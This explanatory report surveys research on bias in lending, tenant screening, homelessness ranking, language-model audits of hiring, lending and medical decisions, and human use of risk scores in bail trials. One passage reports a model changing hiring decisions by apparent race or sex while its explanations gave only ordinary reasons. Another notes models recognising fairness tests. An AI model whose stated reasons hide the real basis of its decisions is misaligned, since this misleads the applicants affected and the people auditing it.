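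Researchers also disagree about whether the interest rate is the right thing to measure. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as points, to get a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) examined both rates and points for FHA loans and found racial gaps in interest rates that were offset by differences in points. Lenders seemed to offer everyone the same options, and Black and Hispanic borrowers more often chose a higher rate and a lower upfront payment. That weakens the case that lenders priced these loans unfairly, although a borrower with few savings may not have had much choice.

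### Who gains from a better model

A more accurate measure of risk could widen the gap between racial groups even if every lender priced risk fairly. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage records to compare a traditional default model with a machine learning model that can find more complicated patterns. The machine learning model predicted defaults better, but it lowered the estimated risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of White borrowers.

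In an invented example, an old model gives 100 White and 100 Black borrowers the same 10% risk of default. A new model gives half of these 200 people a 5% risk and the other half a 15% risk. If 60 of the White borrowers and 40 of the Black borrowers are in the safer half, the average risk becomes 9% for White borrowers and 11% for Black borrowers. The two groups' average interest rates will now differ, although no one's chance of repaying has changed.

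Fuster and colleagues found that most of the change came from the new model's greater flexibility in using legitimate information, and little from its inferring people's race from other facts. Removing proxies for race would therefore not have prevented the change.

In the researchers' simulated market, machine learning slightly increased the number of people who could get a loan and slightly narrowed the racial gap in approvals, but interest rates became more unequal. A bank that reported only its approval rates would therefore appear to have become fairer.

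### Thin credit files

A credit model's precision is limited by the data in people's credit files. People who have borrowed little, or mostly from lenders that don't report to credit bureaus, have thin files, which contain little evidence of whether they will repay.

Imagine two groups of 200 people. In each, 100 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 100 have a 75% chance. A lender requires at least a 90% chance. The first group has full files, so the lender can tell the two kinds of borrower apart. It knows nothing about individuals in the second group, so it estimates everyone's chance at the group's average, 85%.

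| | Full files | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 people at 95%, 100 at 75% | 200 people at 85% |
| Approved | 100 | 0 |
| People who would repay | 170 | 170 |
| Of these, refused | 75 (44%) | 170 (100%) |

Both sets of scores are calibrated. Of the people who score 85%, exactly 85% would repay, so an auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. The groups also have the same base rate of repayment and differ only in how much the lender knows about them.

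Even when the second group's files aren't empty, a modest difference in their quality can shut out the whole group. If the files sort people correctly 80% of the time, 80 of the 100 people who look safe will be safe. The 100 have an average chance of repaying of 91%, so the lender approves them all. If the files are right only 70% of the time, the average falls to 89% and the lender approves nobody.

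Thin files can also help people. If the lender required only 80%, it would approve all 200 people in the second group and only 100 in the first. Thin files hurt people when lenders are selective, and the refusals then keep those files thin.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores in the US mortgage market are less precise for groups that lenders have historically underserved. Most of the imprecision came from the credit reports, and little of it from the way the scoring models used them. They estimated that making scores equally precise for every group would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

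That estimate comes from a model of how lenders behave, not from an actual change in lending, so the exact figure is uncertain. It still suggests focusing on getting lenders more information about people with thin credit files. A fairness adjustment to the score would not provide any, but a record of paying rent on time, which few credit files include, could help lenders identify the safe borrowers among them.

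### What landlords see

A renter's file can contain errors as well as too little information. In 2023, TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million to settle FTC and CFPB charges about its tenant reports. The agencies alleged that the reports included sealed eviction cases and listed some cases more than once, which could lead a landlord to mistake one case for several.

No one has a reliable national figure for how many reports contain an error. Even a rare error can account for a large share of the eviction filings that landlords see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a real eviction filing, and the screening company wrongly attaches a stranger's filing to 1% of the other 950. About 16% of the applicants with a filing on their report, roughly 10 of 60, would then have someone else's. If the error rate were 3% in a group with many shared surnames, that share would rise to 36%.

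Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon (2021), in *Racial Discrimination in Housing*, interviewed landlords in several cities and found that large landlords tended to rely on screening algorithms, while smaller ones relied more on gut feeling. Some of the smaller landlords visited applicants' current homes to see how they lived. Landlords who don't use scores can still discriminate. A home visit gives them plenty of room to act on prejudice, and it leaves even less of a record than a score does.

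Rental records are the scarcest in housing mainly because no law like the one for mortgages requires landlords to report who applied, whom they refused or why. Screening companies keep the reports, but thousands of separate landlords make the decisions and often record them on paper or not at all. Without both sets of records, researchers can't calculate refusal rates by race, let alone check whether low-scoring applicants would have paid their rent. Lawsuits such as the one over SafeRent's scores have revealed some of this information, one company at a time.

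Complaints are a poor substitute, and they have become harder to count. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the federal housing and justice departments refused to share their complaint data for the first time since the series began in 1996. The alliance compiled the Justice Department's cases from the department's public website. The Justice Department and private fair housing groups handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The drop doesn't mean that discrimination fell, because funding cuts forced some of the groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, leaving people with fewer places to complain.

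### Ranking people for shelter

Most American cities have far fewer subsidised homes than homeless people, so they rank applicants by need. For years, many used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which gave single adults up to 17 points for problems such as illness, drug use and time spent homeless. The guidance recommended considering people who scored 8 or more for permanent housing with support services.

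A higher score on a homelessness assessment makes a person more likely to get help, so the danger is a score that is too low. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey et al., 2019) examined assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington and found that White people scored higher on average than people of color and were more likely to qualify for permanent supportive housing. In 2023, The Markup found a similar pattern in Los Angeles, where Black and Latino people tended to score lower than White people.

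The questions may be part of the reason. They ask people to tell a stranger about addiction, mental illness and violence, and those who have had bad experiences with public agencies may prefer not to answer. Some points also depend on having used health services. A man with untreated heart disease who avoids hospitals can score 7, while a man who is no sicker but often visits the emergency room scores 8. Using medical spending to measure illness has a similar problem. But without a separate measure of need, researchers can't tell how much of the racial gap is error.

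A more basic weakness was that people who took the questionnaire twice often got different scores, as Brown and colleagues (2018) found in *Reliability and validity of the VI-SPDAT in real-world implementation*. If chance can move someone across the threshold, the ranking is partly random, even within one racial group. OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, announced in late 2020 that it would phase it out.

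Local governments have tried two kinds of replacement. In Los Angeles, university researchers worked with local agencies to redesign the questions and how staff ask them. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, largely stopped using questions and since 2020 has used government records to predict whether, within a year, a person who remains homeless will be jailed, enter a psychiatric hospital or make frequent emergency room visits.

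The Pittsburgh approach spares people an intrusive interview, but it again raises the question of whether the labels reflect need. Jail bookings depend on policing as well as behaviour. Heavier policing of Black residents would count against them in a bail decision, but here it would move them up the list for housing. Hospital use would instead understate the needs of people who stay away from care. The approach uses a separate set of questions for people with too few records, such as newcomers to the county.

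Both kinds of tool rank people by how badly things are likely to go without a home, rather than by how much a home would help. Someone whose risk of jail would fall from 60% to 50% with housing ranks above someone whose risk would fall from 40% to 10%, even though the second person would gain three times as much. To learn who benefits most, a city would have to compare similar people who did and did not get a home, ideally by using a lottery to assign homes among people with nearly equal scores.

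## Name-swap tests on language models

A racial gap in hiring or lending records can come from race itself or from anything linked to it, such as a different school or a shorter credit history. Name-swap tests separate the two by comparing applications that differ only in the name or another sign of identity.

### From employers to language models

Economists developed these tests to study human employers. In the best-known early one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with typically White names and 6.5% of those with typically Black names. The gap was smaller in a later experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives that gap as 2.1 percentage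 points, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points when comparing applications to the same employer.

A human recruiter might notice two résumés that differ only in the name, so researchers have to vary other details and send enough applications for those differences to average out. A language model processes each request separately, so researchers can test it with the same résumé and change only the name.

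### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers then ran a similar test with men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

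These are the results for seven of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
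| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women.

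Most pairs get the same answer twice, so the gap depends on the pairs that don't. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, these 1,396 split pairs would divide roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

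A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so chance can't plausibly explain this one.

The gap looks larger when measured in rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all profiles, and rejected about 10% of the Black-named applicants and 8% of the White-named ones. The four-fifths rule compares acceptance rates, so it would not flag this model, whose ratio is about 0.98.

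A model with almost no average gap can still treat individuals arbitrarily. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in 2025, gave different decisions for the same qualifications in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. Of those pairs, 1,382 favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black name, a gap of 0.16 percentage points (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.5). Some of these differences are probably noise, since a model can answer an identical prompt differently on a second run, even at a setting meant to prevent it.

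### What other tests found in the same old model

This is strong evidence about how each model handles this task. The evidence that bias reversed between generations is weaker, because only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and that model behaves differently in other tests.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned names, work experience, education and skills at random, rather than using matched pairs, so that the groups would be equally qualified on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

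These differences are tiny on a scale of 100, but they matter near a threshold. If an employer accepted everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. A Black woman's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar White man's, a White woman's 1.4 points higher and a Black man's 1.4 points lower.

Averaging over men and women hides much of the penalty for Black men. Among women, Black applicants had a 0.3-point advantage over White ones, while among men they had a 1.4-point disadvantage. With equal numbers of men and women, a test of race alone would show a disadvantage of about half a point:

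(0.3 − 1.4) / 2 = −0.55

Gao and colleagues' race gaps also combine men and women, so they could conceal a similar penalty.

The researchers later extended the experiment from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Their summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models gave women higher scores. Most, and possibly all, gave Black men lower scores than White men, but the article is inconsistent about which.

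*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, found a different pattern using real applications. The researchers obtained the résumés and interview videos of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models from 2024 or earlier rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

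The researchers wondered whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the district's diverse population, so they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted after this change, and also when they reworded the instructions or gave the model only the résumé.

GPT-3.5 therefore behaved in three different ways:

| Test | Task | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
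| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no, entry-level jobs at large firms | Favoured White names | Favoured men |
| An and colleagues | Score out of 100, 20 entry-level jobs | Black men scored lowest, Black women highest | Favoured women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating out of 5, teaching jobs | Favoured minority names | Favoured women |

The tests used different jobs, applications and answer formats, and perhaps different versions of GPT-3.5, so it is unclear which difference changed the result. Because the results differ, it is unsafe to say that older models simply favoured White men.

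### The 85% result from 2024

An earlier study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found a much more consistent preference for White names. Models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test.

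The researchers used three embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to search résumés by converting the job description and every résumé into numbers and keeping the résumés closest to the description. Unlike a chatbot, an embedding model doesn't answer questions such as whether to interview someone, so a developer can't train it to give fairer answers.

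Résumés from the right occupation were, on average, only 0.0437 closer to the job description than résumés from other occupations, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In such a search, a name that changes a résumé's score by even a fraction of that can push the résumé out of the group the recruiter sees.

The 85.1% is the share of statistical tests that favoured White names, not the share of selected applicants who were White, and it doesn't measure how large each gap was. The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan found that matching names by frequency in a different way could change which race the models favoured in most tests. The study is good evidence that a résumé search can respond to names, but a poor guide to what a newer chatbot will do.

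### How the prompt changes the result

Newer chatbots that show little bias on simple prompts can also show a large bias when the prompt is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models simple prompts that told them not to discriminate, and the racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then kept these instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

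When the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description that praised diversity and might have explained the result, gaps of similar size remained in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its explanations gave only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting someone, and none mentioned race or sex.

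Changing the question can also reverse a gap. GPT-4o-mini favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked whether to interview someone. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and four other models, most of them also old, to estimate a salary. All five gave salary estimates that were on average 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions of 2,484 résumés. With GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference averaged $899 a year.

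Their résumés differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave both versions the same wording and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still got a higher estimate from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert with fairness training. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

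The newest models in these hiring tests respond very little to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the yes-or-no gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than half a point.

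The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. An employer could cancel this out by shuffling the order and averaging several rankings.

These results are reassuring about names, but less so for rankings in lending and medicine, where the tests could have missed a gap as large as those in earlier research. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field, compared with thousands of job advertisements in Gao and colleagues' test. When given four applications identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked the purpose of such a request, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may only reflect identical qualifications. Vohra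 and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, where few models mentioned a test unprompted.

### Why newer models might favour Black names

The text a chatbot is first trained on contains people's associations with names. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, first overcorrected this bias and later removed it. The results for OpenAI's models fit that account. The gap was 2.12 points in favor of White names in 2023 and 0.61 points in favor of Black names in 2024, and there was no significant gap in 2026.

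This is plausible but untested. The three models differ in size and training data as well as in post-training. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. A better test would give the same pairs to one model before and after post-training.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) offers indirect support. Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 labeled people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But 18 of the 19 labeled them self-disciplined less often, by an average of 6 points. Removing the stereotype itself should have changed both answers. A change only in the hiring answer would make sense if developers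 had aimed their correction at hiring, where outsiders test most often.

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the signal from inside the model. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers separately for text about Black people and text about White people, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model read a résumé, they set the résumé's position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 2 and 6, every résumé would get a 4.

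This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method is more promising than adding another warning to the prompt, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer using a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

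### Dialect

People also reveal their background through how they write. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. Törnberg wrote short texts with the same content in standard American English and in this dialect, and asked the 19 models the same kinds of questions.

Dialect had the opposite effect from names. Every model rated the writer hireable less often when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points, about ten times the advantage from a Black name. The models were also 77 points less likely to rate the tone as professional.

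An employer's expectation that applicants write in standard English might justify some of the difference in ratings for professional tone, but it doesn't justify the lower intelligence ratings that 16 of the 19 models gave to texts with the same content. The experiment used only 15 pairs of personal introductions for these questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the hireability ratings differed in the same direction in every model.

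An audit that changed only names would have missed bias triggered by dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which models spoke relatively well of African Americans when the prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect revealed it. The contrast was greater in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. Post-training could also make dialect bias worse. The paper cites research showing that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, often give higher scores to standard English.

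Hofmann and colleagues also asked models to judge hypothetical defendants from a short statement that had nothing to do with the crime. The models were more likely to convict defendants whose statement was in African American English, and to sentence them to death rather than life imprisonment for murder. These 2024 experiments used models that are now old, and a court would not decide a case this way. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a more realistic hypothetical danger, in which a judge who uses a language model to help assess risk comes to see one defendant as more aggressive than another who committed the same crime. The paper found bias against the dialect both when models rated texts one at a time and when they compared two.

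### Patients

Medical tests usually state the patient's identity outright. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with the same symptoms but 32 different patient backgrounds. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

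Some of these changes could be reasonable, since a doctor might hesitate to discharge a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to find a medical reason why a richer patient with the same symptoms should get a scan. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found similar problems with sex and insurance. One of them, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women and more frequent transfers for uninsured patients.

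*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the largest recent test of language models on pain treatment, found no consistent bias by race or sex. The study tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and any differences in estimated pain were less than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

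The results for opioids are less certain, because part of the study could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected the results far more than changing the patient did. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's tool could therefore pass a test for racial bias and still give all patients poor advice.

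Young and Matthews also highlight how often a model gives different answers to the same prompt. They cite an experiment in which one medical system changed its action in 8.7% of cases when researchers repeated the prompt exactly. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of decisions, that figure alone would be almost no evidence of bias. The researcher would need to know whether the changes mostly went in one direction.

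### Borrowers

Mortgage tests have moved from stating an applicant's race to using signals a lender might have in practice. In earlier work, Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 test applications from 1,000 real mortgage records and gave GPT-4 Turbo each applicant's race. They found racial disparities in its decisions.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's name. They copied 8,373 loan applications for homes in areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and replaced the area's details in each copy with those of a mostly White area in the same city with a similar average income. The borrower's income, debts and loan stayed the same. Three of four small open models rejected significantly more of the applications from minority areas. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B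 rejected 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, approved the two versions almost equally often, but when it rejected both, it usually gave more reasons for rejecting the version in the minority area. Borrowers use these reasons to decide what to fix before applying again. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps, and some warnings against bias widened them.

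The prompts included the percentage of minority residents, which a lender has no good reason to give a model. Leaving that number out would be an easy improvement, although an address could reveal some of the same information. The study also used only applications that real lenders had rejected, and models much weaker than those in Vohra and Ravikiran's lending test, so we can't infer from it how often a good model would refuse an ordinary borrower. But a test that swapped only names would not have detected this use of neighbourhood.

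### What a changed name leaves out

A name is an imprecise sign of race because it can also suggest social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. If a model marks down an unusual name because it associates it with poverty, the applicant is still harmed, but the researcher may misidentify the cause. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't help separate race from class if most of the names suggest the same class.

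A yes-or-no prompt is also much simpler than a hiring product. A vendor may add a detailed job description, rank hundreds of people or combine the model's rating with other scores, and recruiters may or may not follow the advice. Karvonen and Marks found that a few extra lines about the company can create a gap between groups. An employer would therefore have to test its own system with its real prompts, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

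Even a model that ignores names can produce unequal results, as pymetrics did with game scores. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the real teaching applications, each group's selection rate changed very little. Software could still predict applicants' race and sex from what remained. Karvonen and Marks found that a college was enough to affect the decisions of several models, which favoured candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed one from Georgetown or Emory.

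Careers are much harder to test than names. An auditor who changes Emily to Lakisha knows the two applicants are equally qualified, so any consistent difference in their scores is unfair. Replacing six years of steady work with a career that includes a two-year gap changes the candidate's experience, and some difference in the score might be justified. To find out how much of a difference is justified, the auditor would need to know how people with such gaps perform once hired, and an employer that has always rejected them can't provide that information.

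## Trials and policy changes: what people do with a score

A name-swap test covers only the model's answer, but a recruiter, nurse or judge often reads that answer before anyone acts on it. US guidance and the EU's AI Act both favour keeping a person involved, partly in the hope that they will catch the software's mistakes. But that person could also pass on the software's bias, or add to it by following the software's advice for one group and ignoring it for another.

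### Recruiters with biased advice

In the largest experiment on racially biased advice, people mostly passed the bias on. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 American adults, recruited online, who acted as recruiters. For each job, such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had checked that these four were about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations.

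Participants first chose without advice. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that treated the two groups equally, favoured one moderately, or recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to choose two from one group and one from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI advice | Choices with two White candidates |
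|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% |

The 90% is easy to misread because the other group still got one of the three places. On average, each White candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each candidate from the other group had a 55% chance. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 0.58, which would clearly fail the four-fifths rule.

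Even participants who called the recommendations poor moved heavily towards non-White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing, as employees do in some bias training. They seemed to pick about 13% more candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

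Following the software's advice was reasonable in this experiment, because the four candidates were equally good and participants had no other way to choose between them. Nobody used the software long enough to notice a pattern. Some participants were also careless, and the researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because someone had picked the unqualified candidate. Professional recruiters might do better, but they also work quickly, and an employer shouldn't assume that they will notice bias in a short list.

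### Recommendations and warnings

The wording of the advice may matter as much as the reader's expertise. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Participants read eight call summaries from a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether each summary described him as Black or White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

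Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the groups significantly differently. Some participants saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the model phrased its advice as a recommendation of whom to call, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a White man. At that ratio, clinicians who called the police on 30% of White men would call the police on about 40% of Black men. The odds ratio among non-experts was 1.55. For Muslim men, the ratios were 1.49 among clinicians and 1.72 among non-experts.

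Other participants saw the same model's output in the form of a warning that it had flagged the call for risk of violence. Their decisions showed no significant difference by race or religion. This looks like an easy safeguard, although the margins of error are wide. With warnings, the clinicians' odds ratio for Black men was 1.12, but the data are compatible with values from 0.76 to 1.65.

The evidence is clearer on whether people did what the model suggested. A recommendation from the biased model nearly tripled clinicians' odds of calling the police, while its warnings had no detectable effect. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.7 and a warning by only 1.6. A hospital that switched to warnings would therefore limit the harm from a biased model but lose some of the benefit of an accurate one.

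### The Wisconsin trial

Judges have more experience than most participants in these experiments, and they are accountable for the result. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must first pay cash bail. The county agreed to a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use. The PSA rates from 1 to 6 the risk that the person will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence and comes with a recommendation on bail. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex.

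*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the commissioner only if the case number was even. The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each for two years.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly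 either.

The finding that the score did not change the racial gap is less certain than it sounds. In Imai and colleagues' early data on 1,891 cases, 76.6% of White people and 72.7% of non-White people received signature bonds without the score. With the score, the figures were 75.0% and 73.7%. The gap shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, but the margin of error on that change is about 8 points either way. The final analysis had more cases, which makes a large effect less likely, but a small one could still have gone undetected. The same commissioners also handled cases with and without the score, so anything they learned from it could have influenced their decisions in both sets of cases and hidden part of its effect.

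Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disappointing outcome. First, the score sorted people poorly, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, bail seemed to deter very few people. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would break the rules on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For everyone else, the commissioner's choice could affect whether they sat in jail but not whether they broke the rules, so even a perfect score would have prevented little crime.

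### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

The trial also offers a partial solution to the selective labels problem. If the commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment still reveals whether the score reduced mistakes. Imai and colleagues' early counts illustrate the method:

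| Per 100 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4 | 53.1 |

The top row contains the false negatives, people released without bail who went on to commit a crime. The false positives are people who had to pay cash bail but would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Suppose that H people in every 100 would commit no crime on a signature bond. Then:

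false positives without the score = H − 52.4

false positives with the score = H − 53.1

Nobody knows H, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so subtracting one line from the other removes it. The result is a fall of 0.7 false positives and 1.1 false negatives per 100 cases. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in a slightly updated version of the data.

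In cases where the county's commissioner did not see the PSA score, the commissioner set cash bail 25% of the time, while the PSA would have recommended it 36% of the time. Following the PSA would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the commissioner made, mainly because it would have meant setting bail for more harmless people. A large language model also did worse than the commissioner.

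### The same score in Utah

In Utah, the PSA's recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial covering 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges made their first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and usually set cash bail.

The score had a clearer effect on these judges. When it favoured release without bail, they ordered it in about 28% of cases where they had seen the score and about 20% where they hadn't. Across all cases, the share of people released without bail was 18% without the score and 24% with it. Combining the paper's figures for each type of decision gives a rearrest rate of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The judges were therefore more lenient on bail without a detectable rise in rearrests, although some people released without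 bail would have stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky shows how much judges' decisions depend on being told what to do with a score. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that they set no money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The scores stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect of the recommendation itself.

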